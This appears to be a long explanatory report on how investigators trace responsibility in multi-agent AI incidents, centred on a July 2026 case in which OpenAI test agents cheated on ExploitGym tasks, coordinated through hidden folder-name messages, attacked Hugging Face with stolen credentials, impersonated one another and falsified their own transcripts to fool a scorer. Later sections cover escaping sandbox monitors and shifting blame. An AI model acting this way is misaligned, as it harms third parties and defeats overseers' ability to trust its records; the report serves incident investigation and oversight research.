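Some philosophers think that blame can never rest with the agent. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires the ability to make commitments and be the author of one's acts, and that current language models lack this ability. On this view, "Noted." only looked like a promise. Other sceptics, as *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) summarises them, object that AI systems lack consciousness and moral understanding, or that they behave in accordance with reasons without acting for those reasons. A practical objection is that Biller can't pay the £20, and blaming it would give the companies involved an excuse. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes how developers, providers and users can each point to the complexity of a system to play down their own part.

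Others in the same summary hold that a system with the right abilities, such as rationality and normative judgement, could be a moral agent in principle. The legal argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside a model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to corporate law, which holds a firm liable as a single entity instead of pursuing its individual employees, and suggests something similar for groups of agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that if an agent causes harm and no owner can be found, nobody can be held responsible under a law that can only pursue humans.

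But a firm can be held liable for harm because it has assets to lose. An agent could be held liable in the same way only if it had money or permissions that somebody could take away. That may be worth arranging for agents without owners. In the invoice case, every agent has an operator, so holding Biller itself liable would add nothing. An investigator still has to establish what Biller did to know which company to approach.

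Deciding which company to blame is harder. Anita Srinivasan (2026), on a Berkeley law journal's blog, argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, while one request may pass through agents from several companies. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes contractual "firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. At set points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority.

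*Delegation Rights* (2026) would place responsibility on whoever was best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. This suggests that the company that supplied Biller is responsible if Biller ignored a correction in its input, and that the seller is responsible if it had told Checker to check only the customer's name. The paper would also hold an agent's supplier responsible for failing to keep required logs. If Biller's supplier was required to record Biller's inputs and didn't, it would then struggle to defend itself by arguing that nobody can prove Biller received m3.

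## How investigators reconstructed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to exploit a specific software weakness. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But many had tasks with no solution, which ExploitGym's makers had not intended, and some of these agents looked for ways to cheat. They noticed one another's activity in a shared store of software packages and began leaving messages there as folder names. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the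 board.

Most of the attacking agents seem to have wanted to learn how OpenAI would grade their work. They already knew how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to METR, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

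### One attack, three sets of records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how the company ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack, which took hours instead of days. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. At that point, the company didn't know which model was behind the attack.

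A later timeline covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 clusters. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the attackers' logs from an outside computer they had used as a base, then matched them with its own server logs. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. The summary refers to the attacker as "the agent", in the singular, and gives stealing the test's solutions as its inferred goal.

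OpenAI had different evidence. An alert on July 19 led its staff to suspicious activity on its own systems, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved. The two companies then compared their findings, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also come across OpenAI's server name and an outside storage account that OpenAI was investigating. El Yadouni and Li's system uses distinctive values like these to link two steps. The companies needed only a few of them to establish that they were investigating the same attack, but couldn't use them to determine which agent had acted on whose message.

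Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' motives. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August, with access to the board and to the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning. They had a model tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose information about the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The researchers didn't check the tags closely, but Hugging Face's inference about motive seems to have been right about a minority of the attackers. Hugging Face would have struggled to do better without access to the agents' reasoning.

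METR and OpenAI both published their reports on August 26, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's beforehand. Their accounts mostly agree but differ on some details. METR writes that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while OpenAI counts 14. According to METR, an agent first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers at around 16:00 on July 11, but OpenAI's timeline quotes an agent that noted its success at 17:24. These may be separate events, or METR's time may be wrong, since METR had to estimate most of its times.

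### From 1.2 million entries to messages

The shared package store held about 20 million files and folders in the area the agents used. Roughly 1.2 million had names starting with "zz". The agents adopted this prefix, probably because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put these names first. A check of the other 18.8 million found traces of cheating but nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

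Most of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files, not messages. Folder names are short, so agents cut each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each piece as a separate entry. The investigators wrote rules to find numbered pieces with the same prefix, put them in order and try to decode the result. This reduced more than a million entries to 5,855 files, of which the investigators could open 4,489. About 63,000 ordinary messages remained.

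The investigators sorted the messages by labels that the agents had written themselves. A message starting with "zzASK" or "zzQ" counted as a question or request, and one starting with "zzHOLD" or "zzVETO" as coordination. They counted 19,327 questions and requests. The largest category, information and ideas, had 37,597 messages, but it also included answers, acknowledgements, greetings and warnings, so its size doesn't show how many ideas the agents shared. About 82,000 entries fitted no category, and most were probably stray pieces of files.

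Sorting by label takes far less work than parsing, and it uses the sender's own description of the message. But it loses distinctions that matter to an investigator. For example, there is no category for corrections, so if Law had posted its objection to Tax's rate on this board as an answer, the rules would have put it in the same group as a greeting.

The agents also had a convention that came close to a reply link. They often ended a question with the label they wanted on the answer. In an exchange that METR published, an agent known as 9180 asked another for help and requested a reply under "zzANSWER9180". The answer had exactly that label, followed by its sender's name. This is better evidence of who answered whom than a human chat log usually provides, but the label identifies only the agent that asked, not the question. If 9180 had three questions open, a reader would still have to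 work out which one the reply answered. Agents also sometimes ignored the convention, as in another exchange where an agent asked for a reply under a numbered label and received one without it.

Counting the messages that agents addressed to one another was harder. The investigators' rule required both a reply-type label, such as "ANSWER", and the word "TO" or "FROM". It found 24,778 messages, which they suspect is far too low. One reason is that the rule skips messages without a reply-type label, including assignments to a named agent and the question from 9180, which names its recipient but begins with "ASK". The investigators tried to improve the count with a list of all known agents' names but ran out of time.

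### Estimating when each agent acted

The transcripts gave only rough start and end times. The steps within each transcript were in order, so a reader could tell whether an agent had seen a message before it acted. But the reader needed a time for each step to compare two agents, for instance to find out which had an idea first.

Agents sometimes learned the time by accident, when they ran a command that printed the date or received a web page with a fresh timestamp. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly. If step $a$ happened at time $t_a$ and step $b$ at $t_b$, their estimate for a step $k$ in between was

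$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a).$$

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 220. Step 205 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:02:30. But if step 204 ran a program for eight minutes, step 205 can't have happened before 14:08.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from the rest. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters, so a hidden time usually had other known times close to it. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 steps. The ten times that the investigators thought they had read directly were right to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated with the formula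 were right to within a few minutes.

That is accurate enough to establish which day a project began or which hour the attack escalated, but it may not be accurate enough to show which agent was first when two made the same discovery a few minutes apart.

### Tracing messages to their writers

Any agent could post under any name, so the name on a message did not prove who wrote it. To test whether they could trace messages to the actions that created them, the investigators picked 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for those actions.

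The search found the exact step for 93 messages. It traced six more to an agent, or to a script that an agent had left running, but not to a specific step, and it couldn't identify the sender of one. Most of the missing steps were missing because a transcript ended too early or had a gap where the agent's virtual computer had restarted from an earlier state. A restart erased part of the transcript and of the agent's memory, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about seeing messages that it had written but couldn't remember.

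From this, METR concludes that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's traffic, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. Both figures are somewhat imprecise because they are based on only 100 messages. The standard 95% interval is about 95% to nearly 100% for finding the agent, and 86% to 97% for finding the step.

Tracing also confirmed that a name on the board usually belonged to one agent throughout, which the investigators had at first doubted. But agents sometimes impersonated others by mistake, and some later started signing their messages.

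### Matching writers with readers

To learn who had responded to a message, the investigators built a second collection from the transcripts instead of the board. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol go through every transcript one context window (the text the agent could see at once) at a time. In each window, the model picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, and briefly summarized what each meant in context. A program then matched the messages read with the messages written.

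The summaries were necessary because many messages are strings of abbreviations joined by underscores, which even the investigators often couldn't interpret without the surrounding transcript.

The result contains about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, many more than were on the board. Some appear twice because a read and its write didn't match, which the investigators think happened 2% to 10% of the time. More of the excess probably comes from messages that agents tried to post but couldn't, for instance because they were too long.

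The model listed a read only if the agent did something with the message beyond seeing it, so the collection doesn't show every message an agent saw. If Biller had read Law's correction on this board and ignored it, the collection would contain the correction but not list Biller as its reader. Investigators looking into negligence would need to know about that read, and could find it only by searching the transcripts again.

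The matching worked best on small, well-defined questions, such as how personal mailboxes spread. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but none ever did. Around five hours later, another agent, 23619E, created a similar folder. METR believes it invented the mailbox independently, because its transcript includes reasoning that this wasn't the existing convention and that it might introduce one. Someone with only the board would probably conclude that it had copied the idea. The earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found came later that day, when an agent inspected a mailbox about seven minutes after its creation, reasoned that it would use "this new convention", and made its own.

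### Scoring how much a message mattered

For each read, GPT-5.6 Sol also gave a score from 1 to 5 for how much the reader changed what it did. To see which projects had the most effect in a given hour, the investigators squared the scores and added them up:

$$\text{weight} = \sum_{\text{reads}} s^2.$$

A read with a score of 5 therefore counts for 25 and one with a score of 1 counts for 1, so a message that completely redirects three readers counts as much as one that barely affects 75. The data don't require squaring, and without it the 75 slight reactions would count five times as much as the three strong ones.

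At around 16:00 on July 11, a majority of the board's traffic concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the share was about 90% among messages that the model rated as highly important.

Of the investigation's measures, this score comes closest to capturing influence. But it rests on a model's reading of the logs rather than on reruns. The model saw an agent read a message and then do something new, and judged that the message was the reason. An agent with an impossible task might have turned to Hugging Face without the message. In Chidichimo's experiments, frontier models were poor at predicting whether messages would lead an agent to break a rule. The model scoring these logs had an easier job, since it could see what the agent did next and often its stated reasons. Even so, METR gives no figure for how often a person would agree with the scores, or how often they match what happens when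 someone removes the message.

### Following one coordinator's assignments

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its ExploitGym task. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over its work. OpenAI redacted part of the new agent's name, so METR prints it as PHASEONE[big]. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of which split up the work and passed parts of it on.

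METR traced the assignments received by 30 randomly chosen agents. Nine had received at least one that came from PHASEONE[big], either directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%. Missing links would also make the count too low, especially for long chains of delegation.

The figure measures how far one agent's requests spread, not how many agents obeyed them. PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, but it didn't lead the attack. Other agents did most of the coordinating, and PHASEONE[big]'s share of all assignments on the board fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11. Among the 100 recruits whose motives the model tagged, only 25 joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or because they were dividing up the work. Most seem to have joined because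 the attack looked useful, so removing one coordinator might not have stopped the attack.

At first, the investigators didn't know that this agent existed. They thought "PHASEONE" was the name of a phase in one of the big projects, which is a natural reading of a message such as "PHASEONE assigns this to you". They discovered the mistake only on their third visit, when they had enough transcripts to see an agent writing under that name. Until then, any graph of who directed whom would have lacked one of its most important agents, and checking the links more carefully would not have revealed the omission.

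The investigators also followed one project from start to finish. An agent called 49903 had an idea for learning how the scorer worked, and several others tried it on July 9 with little success. The idea faded until PHASEONE[big] read the early reports and put new agents in charge. The new agents recruited volunteers who had little of their own budget left, and a dozen or more agents offered to help the most promising one. That volunteer got a partial answer on July 11. The investigators could draw this as a path through named agents and dated messages, much like a dependency graph. However, METR admits that it has lost track of which agent produced one passage of reasoning it describes.

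### The transcripts missing at first

METR's published figures are based on about 1,300 transcripts, but the investigators started with far fewer. They received about 80 on their first visit, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems. By August 6, the investigators had a combined set of about 285 transcripts and no good way to tell what was missing.

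The investigators used the test with 100 random messages to address this problem. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, found the writers of a quarter of them, and estimated that the set contained around 30% of the relevant activity.

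On August 3, METR had offered to go ahead with the existing transcripts as long as it could describe their limits, and OpenAI had agreed because assembling a complete set would take much longer. After the test result, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the board's address in every ExploitGym run. The larger set contained the evidence about PHASEONE and also showed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

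Without the test, the report would have described the attack from less than a third of the evidence. That evidence could also have been skewed, because a search for signs of intrusion tends to find agents that broke into things and miss those that organised others or worked on something else. The test takes little effort and requires no knowledge of the attack, so any investigator who has the messages as well as a selected set of transcripts could run it.

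### How far to trust the AI analysts

The 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read in full. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work to read. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. In each of twelve sweeps, the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to alert a human.

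The AI analysts made mistakes that took a while to notice. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a figure. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A model that sorted messages by project couldn't reliably tell plans to falsify transcripts from plans to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two groups. METR believes a reasonable human researcher, with the same instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of these errors.

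GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to one of Hugging Face's private code collections and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the agent had approval from others on the board. METR worries that its anecdotes may make the agents look more honest and better coordinated than they were. The worry about coordination applies directly to the finding about PHASEONE[big].

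The analysts might also have misled the investigators on purpose. About 5% of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that analyzed the evidence. METR saw no sign of lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

Checking was difficult because the AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and the raw messages were hard to understand. Some of the output went largely unread, including most of the analysis from the sweeps on joint projects and on team structure, the two most relevant to who directed whom.

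A different approach is to make each claim easy to check. Hua, Coscia and Endert (2026), in *Targeted and Traceable Investigation of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogue via Semantic Bundling*, tried this on a fictional case from the VAST Challenge, a contest in visual data analysis. In the case, a property company called TenantThread has agreed to a merger that must stay secret until 6 p.m. on a certain day, but the news gets out about an hour early. Contestants receive the company's AI agents' messages from the preceding weeks and have to work out what led to the leak, whether the agents involved were behaving unusually, and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

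Hua and colleagues had a language model turn the messages into a graph of short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. A user picks an agent in the graph, and the model summarises only the statements around it. Clicking on a sentence in the summary shows the statements behind it and the documents they came from. This lets a reader check in seconds what an AI analyst wrote, though the analyst can still leave something out.

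Using this, they found that the agent in charge of social media had hinted at the merger twice in advance, the second time by tagging both companies' chief executives. On the day itself, a journal published the story, the legal agent decided that secrecy no longer mattered, and both agents confirmed the merger from their personal accounts. Hua and colleagues don't report how the journal got the story, so it's unclear whether the earlier hints caused the leak. They also report no accuracy figures, and the case has only 23 documents, few enough for a person to read in full. They found the social media agent partly because it had so many connections in the graph. That method would be risky on a board like OpenAI's, where an agent that posts often may only be asking for help.

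### What the investigators could not examine

A month before its report appeared, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of serious incidents like this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks such researchers need. The table compares that list with the access researchers had at OpenAI.

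| Access proposed | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the internal model behind about 95% of the attackers |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments themselves | About 1,300 transcripts, with no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations of some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because how the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope |

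The first row matters most for questions of influence. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model, and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just broken into another company, but it ruled out counterfactual reruns for nearly all the agents.

OpenAI investigated the origins of the behaviour (the last row of the table). It used monitoring models to search the records of a training run that had contributed to the internal model, and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as training went on. OpenAI suspects that this communication grew out of training agents to work in teams, but outsiders haven't been able to check that explanation.

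The investigators also depended on OpenAI for resources and access. OpenAI let them use about $400,000 worth of its models' time for free, and raised the speed tenfold over the three visits. It also had to switch off the safety filters that at first interfered with their work, the same obstacle that had led Hugging Face to use an open model. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact anything non-public, although METR states that no unexplained redaction affected its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls on drafting and redaction.

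Other researchers have tried to specify in advance what investigators should be able to request. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agents' tools. They note that public reports usually leave out an agent's reasoning. In the mailbox case, that reasoning was the evidence that distinguished copying from independent invention. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds that no standard exists for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. It suggests that a full description of an agent may have to include its connections to other agents and any messages they exchanged.

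On OpenAI's systems, a list like that would have worked only if somebody had known where to look. The agents' messages were folder names in a package store, and OpenAI had no reason to read these as messages until it discovered the board. Agents had used an earlier board in the same store since May. Staff responding to an alert on June 27 recognised it, but OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise its significance. On July 6 the company switched to a fresh copy of the store. METR reports that this erased the earlier messages, while OpenAI says that it had preserved the old copy's storage. Either way, the investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, and almost all public information about how the agents first learned to use such boards comes from OpenAI.

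## When agents falsify or hide their communication

The usual methods for recovering links assume that the log is accurate. Du and Chen criticise failure attribution for this because a verdict is "only as trustworthy as the log it was computed from". The same criticism applies to thread recovery and dependency graphs. In the July 2026 attack, agents altered parts of their own transcripts, posted under one another's names, communicated outside the main board, and wrote in a shorthand that outsiders struggled to read. Only the altered transcripts were clearly meant to deceive, and the intended target seems to have been a program.

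### Who sent a message

Suppose Biller had posted m7 ("Approved.") in the invoice log under Checker's name. A thread-splitting program would still put m7 with the invoice, and a dependency graph would still link it to m6. But an investigator would blame Checker for missing an error in an invoice it may never have seen, and wouldn't know that Biller had approved its own work.

A false name can also cause a message to be assigned to the wrong thread, because programs such as StructuralBERT use the sender as evidence. If Law had posted its correction as Planner on a busy board, such a program might have placed it in a conversation Planner was having at the time.

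According to METR, at around 07:00 on July 13 an agent announced that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered something it hadn't intended. This is the best-documented mix-up on OpenAI's board. The agent blamed confusion over names. Many names were easy to confuse. For example, 23619B, 23619E and 23619F apparently shared a task number.

Some agents then began digitally signing their messages. Anyone with a sender's published key could check that the holder of the matching private key wrote the message. The first key appeared at 07:33, and within two and a half hours 19 agents had published one. They sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day, 90 of them from the first signer. An investigator can group these messages by writer without trusting the names attached to them.

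But the signed messages make up less than 1% of the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages on the board. They also came too late to show who had directed the attack, since all eleven of its most important coordinators had stopped running by early on July 12.

The signatures also don't prove who sent a message, because nothing tied a name to an agent before it published a key. An impostor who published a key first could have signed as another agent from then on. METR also found an agent that apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature. An investigator who assumed that every recipient had verified the sender would be wrong about what that agent knew and how careful it had been.

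Investigators can get better evidence by tracing a message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, as METR did with its sample of 100. This works whether or not the message is signed, but only if they have the transcript.

### Whether every message was captured

A program that looks for a message's parent will often pick one even if the true parent is missing from the log. If Law had sent its correction through a channel that wasn't logged, the program would attach Biller's "Noted." to the price, and the log would show no objection to the tax rate. A dependency graph has the same problem, because it can trace an error only to the earliest recorded step.

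Missing messages also shift blame towards the agents that appear in the log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records one agent's call to an outside service, which returned sensitive data, but not the agent that had assigned the task. A reader of that log could only question the agent that made the call.

OpenAI estimates that the copy of the main board contains at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package store. This is consistent with METR's understanding, but METR didn't check the figure carefully. If the 70,000 messages and files on the board are 95% of the total, about 3,700 are missing. Agents also passed files to each other outside the store, though METR's scans suggest this was a small part of the traffic.

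The missing messages are unlikely to be a random sample. Even if the board held 95% of all messages, a team that did most of its planning elsewhere could barely appear on it.

The missing 5% can matter when deciding who had an idea first. Within an hour of the main board's creation, an agent called c03220 posted there about a way to work out the tasks' answers without solving them. Agents had opened a smaller board elsewhere about five hours earlier, and it also contained messages about the method. METR doesn't know when agents posted those messages, so it can't tell which board the idea appeared on first. Anyone with only the main board would credit c03220 with the idea.

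A search for known channels can miss new ones. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package store on July 6, and by July 8 agents were exchanging messages in it again. METR ran one scan for communication outside the main board and another for attempts to delete messages, and the second scan found a channel that the first had missed.

The scan for deletions found agents that had tried to edit or delete messages, but none that had succeeded. METR thinks it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, partly because they had little reason to. It can't rule this out, because by July 19 agents had administrator access to the computers that ran the package store, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until the following day. METR had no transcripts from that final period.

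### Whether the record matches what happened

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three reasons an investigator may fail to trace a cause: the record is incomplete, the decisive step is hard to identify, or no decisive step exists. A spoofed record, one that an agent has falsified, is in one way worse than an incomplete record because nothing looks missing.

If Biller looks up the tax rate and gets 25%, but its transcript shows 20%, a dependency graph would trace the wrong invoice to the lookup, and the blame would fall on whoever maintains the tax table. A counterfactual rerun that reused the recorded lookup result would give Biller the false 20% and produce the same wrong invoice.

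METR found clear evidence of spoofed entries in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small, obvious tests. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the output as "SPOOFTEST". The falsification became more thorough over time. On July 9, agents could add false text to a true result, but the true result remained visible. From July 11, they could keep the true result out of the transcript, and a few hours later some could make the transcript show a different command from the one that had run.

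The investigators learned of this only on their third visit. Their first scan for deception missed the spoofing, and the 96 cases come from follow-up work on a later scan specifically for tampering. That scan also missed several cases they knew about, including one by PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the board. METR thinks this was mostly because the spoofing was too complex for the scanning model to follow.

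Known cases can be used to correct such a count. Suppose the investigators had known of 20 spoofed transcripts from other evidence, and the scan had found 15 of them. If those 20 were typical, the scan would have a detection rate of 75%, and the true total would be about

$$\frac{96}{0.75} = 128.$$

METR doesn't give the numbers needed for this calculation. It says only that it expects the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%.

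At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. Transcripts altered for that purpose can also fool a human investigator. The scans found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people, which is some reassurance about motive, but the scans relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack.

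The agents didn't try to falsify their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. After the "SPOOFTEST" result, for instance, the agent noted in its reasoning that the spoof had worked. So the transcripts often contained both the false entry and the evidence against it. METR looked for subtler or larger-scale spoofing and found none, but acknowledges that if spoofing were successful enough, it might be impossible to detect from the transcript.

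### Comparing independent records

An agent that can alter its own transcript usually can't alter a record that someone else keeps, so comparing the two can reveal a false entry even when the transcript looks consistent on its own. For example, if a transcript shows an agent reading documentation while Hugging Face's server log shows the same agent downloading private data, one of the two records is wrong.

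One agent used a similar check to test whether a spoof had worked. It issued a command that should have created a file and printed some text. The output in the transcript was false, and the missing file showed that the command had never run.

Different kinds of falsification call for different comparisons:

| What is false or missing | What to compare it with | When the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
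| Sender's name on the board | Transcript of the agent that posted the message | The transcript is missing or ends too early |
| Deleted message | Transcripts of its writer and readers | The post may have failed in the first place |
| Action or result in a transcript | Logs of the outside server involved | The action never left the agent's own computer |
| Message on an unknown channel | Transcripts of the agents that used it | Nobody has collected those transcripts |

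In its test with 100 messages, METR started from the board and looked for each message's writer, so the test could reveal missing transcripts but not deleted messages. Finding deleted messages requires starting from the transcripts and checking whether each message an agent posted is still on the board. METR took its second collection of messages from the transcripts, but it included many that agents had tried and failed to post. A message's absence from the board is therefore weak evidence of deletion unless the transcript also shows that the post succeeded or that another agent read it.

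Two records can also disagree when nobody has falsified anything. METR found one apparent case of spoofing that seemed to predate the board. It now thinks the transcript was out of order, its own time estimate was far off, or the event wasn't tampering.

Agreement between the board and the transcripts is reassuring only if the same agents couldn't have changed both. By July 19, agents had enough access to the package store that they could probably have edited the board. If they had also learned to edit past entries in their transcripts, they could have made the two match. Hugging Face's server logs would be a stronger check on the attack itself. METR relied on Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines for some technical details, but doesn't report comparing the transcripts with the server logs entry by entry.

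### What the words mean

In May, an agent left one of the first known notes in OpenAI's package store. According to OpenAI, it read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", which is easy to understand. The first message on the main board in July was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent was asking for help because the software flaw it had to use produced output that no other part of the program read, or "consumed".

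Other agents often understood such messages immediately. METR suggests this is because they were copies of the same model, or of similar ones, working on similar tasks. The agents also gave ordinary words special meanings. A "poisoned" agent had seen the answer to its task in a way it thought the scorer would penalize, and a "causal" scorer checked how an agent had got its answer. METR never found out what one agent meant when it asked another to "bind" a forgery.

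There is no sign that the agents adopted this shorthand to keep people out. The board limited message length, and the agents already shared most of the context.

The shorthand may even help split a log into threads, since messages about the same task often share an unusual code. It causes more trouble for labeling messages and assigning blame. In one exchange, an agent was considering an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task. Another agent replied "GO" and "YES_if_you_accept_permadeath". A parser could label this as an instruction, a permission or a request for consent. If the experiment had caused harm, the second agent's share of the blame would depend on which label was correct.

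Fake messages can mislead anyone reconstructing a system. When Cheung and colleagues added plausible ones between agents, the best method's F1 score for inferring who could send to whom fell from over 0.87 to 0.62. They designed the fake messages to help owners keep their systems' designs secret, so the result doesn't show how well misbehaving agents would hide their communication.

### Less reasoning to read

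METR's investigators could interpret the board largely because they had the agents' reasoning. They used it to understand the shorthand, identify spoofed entries, and tell copied ideas from independent ones. Future investigators may have less of the agents' reasoning to work with.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. One is their need to write down their working to solve hard problems. According to a Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without visible working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for the earlier models tested.

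Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks, covering coding and general knowledge as well as mathematics. Without written reasoning, models such as GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of task at which models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but they support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

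An agent could read a message, decide to act on it and write nothing about why, which would make it harder to reconstruct who responded to whom. A decision like Biller's would take a student less than forty minutes. In a long project such as the Hugging Face attack, agents would probably still write down much of their planning, but the brief decisions that link one agent's message to another's action might not appear in the transcript.

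AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Many of METR's transcripts were far longer than that, so an agent trying to hide something might well have mentioned it somewhere. The news article notes that the report has no data on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

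Investigators may miss more when they have only a record of actions. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. An investigator working afterwards has more time and more records than a live monitor, so the figures don't directly measure how often investigations would fail.

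### Agents that shift the blame

An agent could hide its own part in a failure and also make another agent look responsible. METR describes no case of this in July, and there seems to be no published test of how often standard failure attribution identifies the wrong agent when an agent is trying to shift the blame. The accuracy figures from datasets such as Who&When come from ordinary failures, so they are weak evidence of how accurate attribution would be in this situation.

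The closest work is by Du and Chen, whose audit system requires agents to sign their messages. In their tests on simulated accidents, forged entries didn't change the verdict, but this is a modest result because the system discards any entry with an invalid signature before it assigns responsibility. Du and Chen call the corresponding proof a "mechanism check".

They also analyse a harder case, in which a malicious agent signs its own messages honestly but makes its harmful conduct depend on what an innocent agent has written. Suppose Biller has decided to undercharge the customer only if Prices posts a quote before noon. Prices does so, and the invoice is wrong. Every entry in the log is genuine, and the error disappears in a rerun without the quote. Under the but-for test, Prices is therefore a cause of the error, even though it did nothing wrong.

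Checking the record can't fix this, because the record is true. Du and Chen's system relies instead on its test of duty. Prices was a cause but breached no duty, so it isn't culpable. Du and Chen prove that an agent that follows its rules can never be found culpable in this way, whatever the others do.

The proof assumes that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. The July investigation met neither of the first two conditions, because OpenAI had locked away the main model and agents had communicated outside the main board.

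## Recording the links as they happen

Investigators often have to infer links that a program could have recorded at the time. The program that passes Tax's "20%." to Biller, for example, already has the message, the recipient and the time, and could log all three. Engineers use the term provenance for a record, made as events happen, of where each output came from and who produced it.

### The PROV vocabulary

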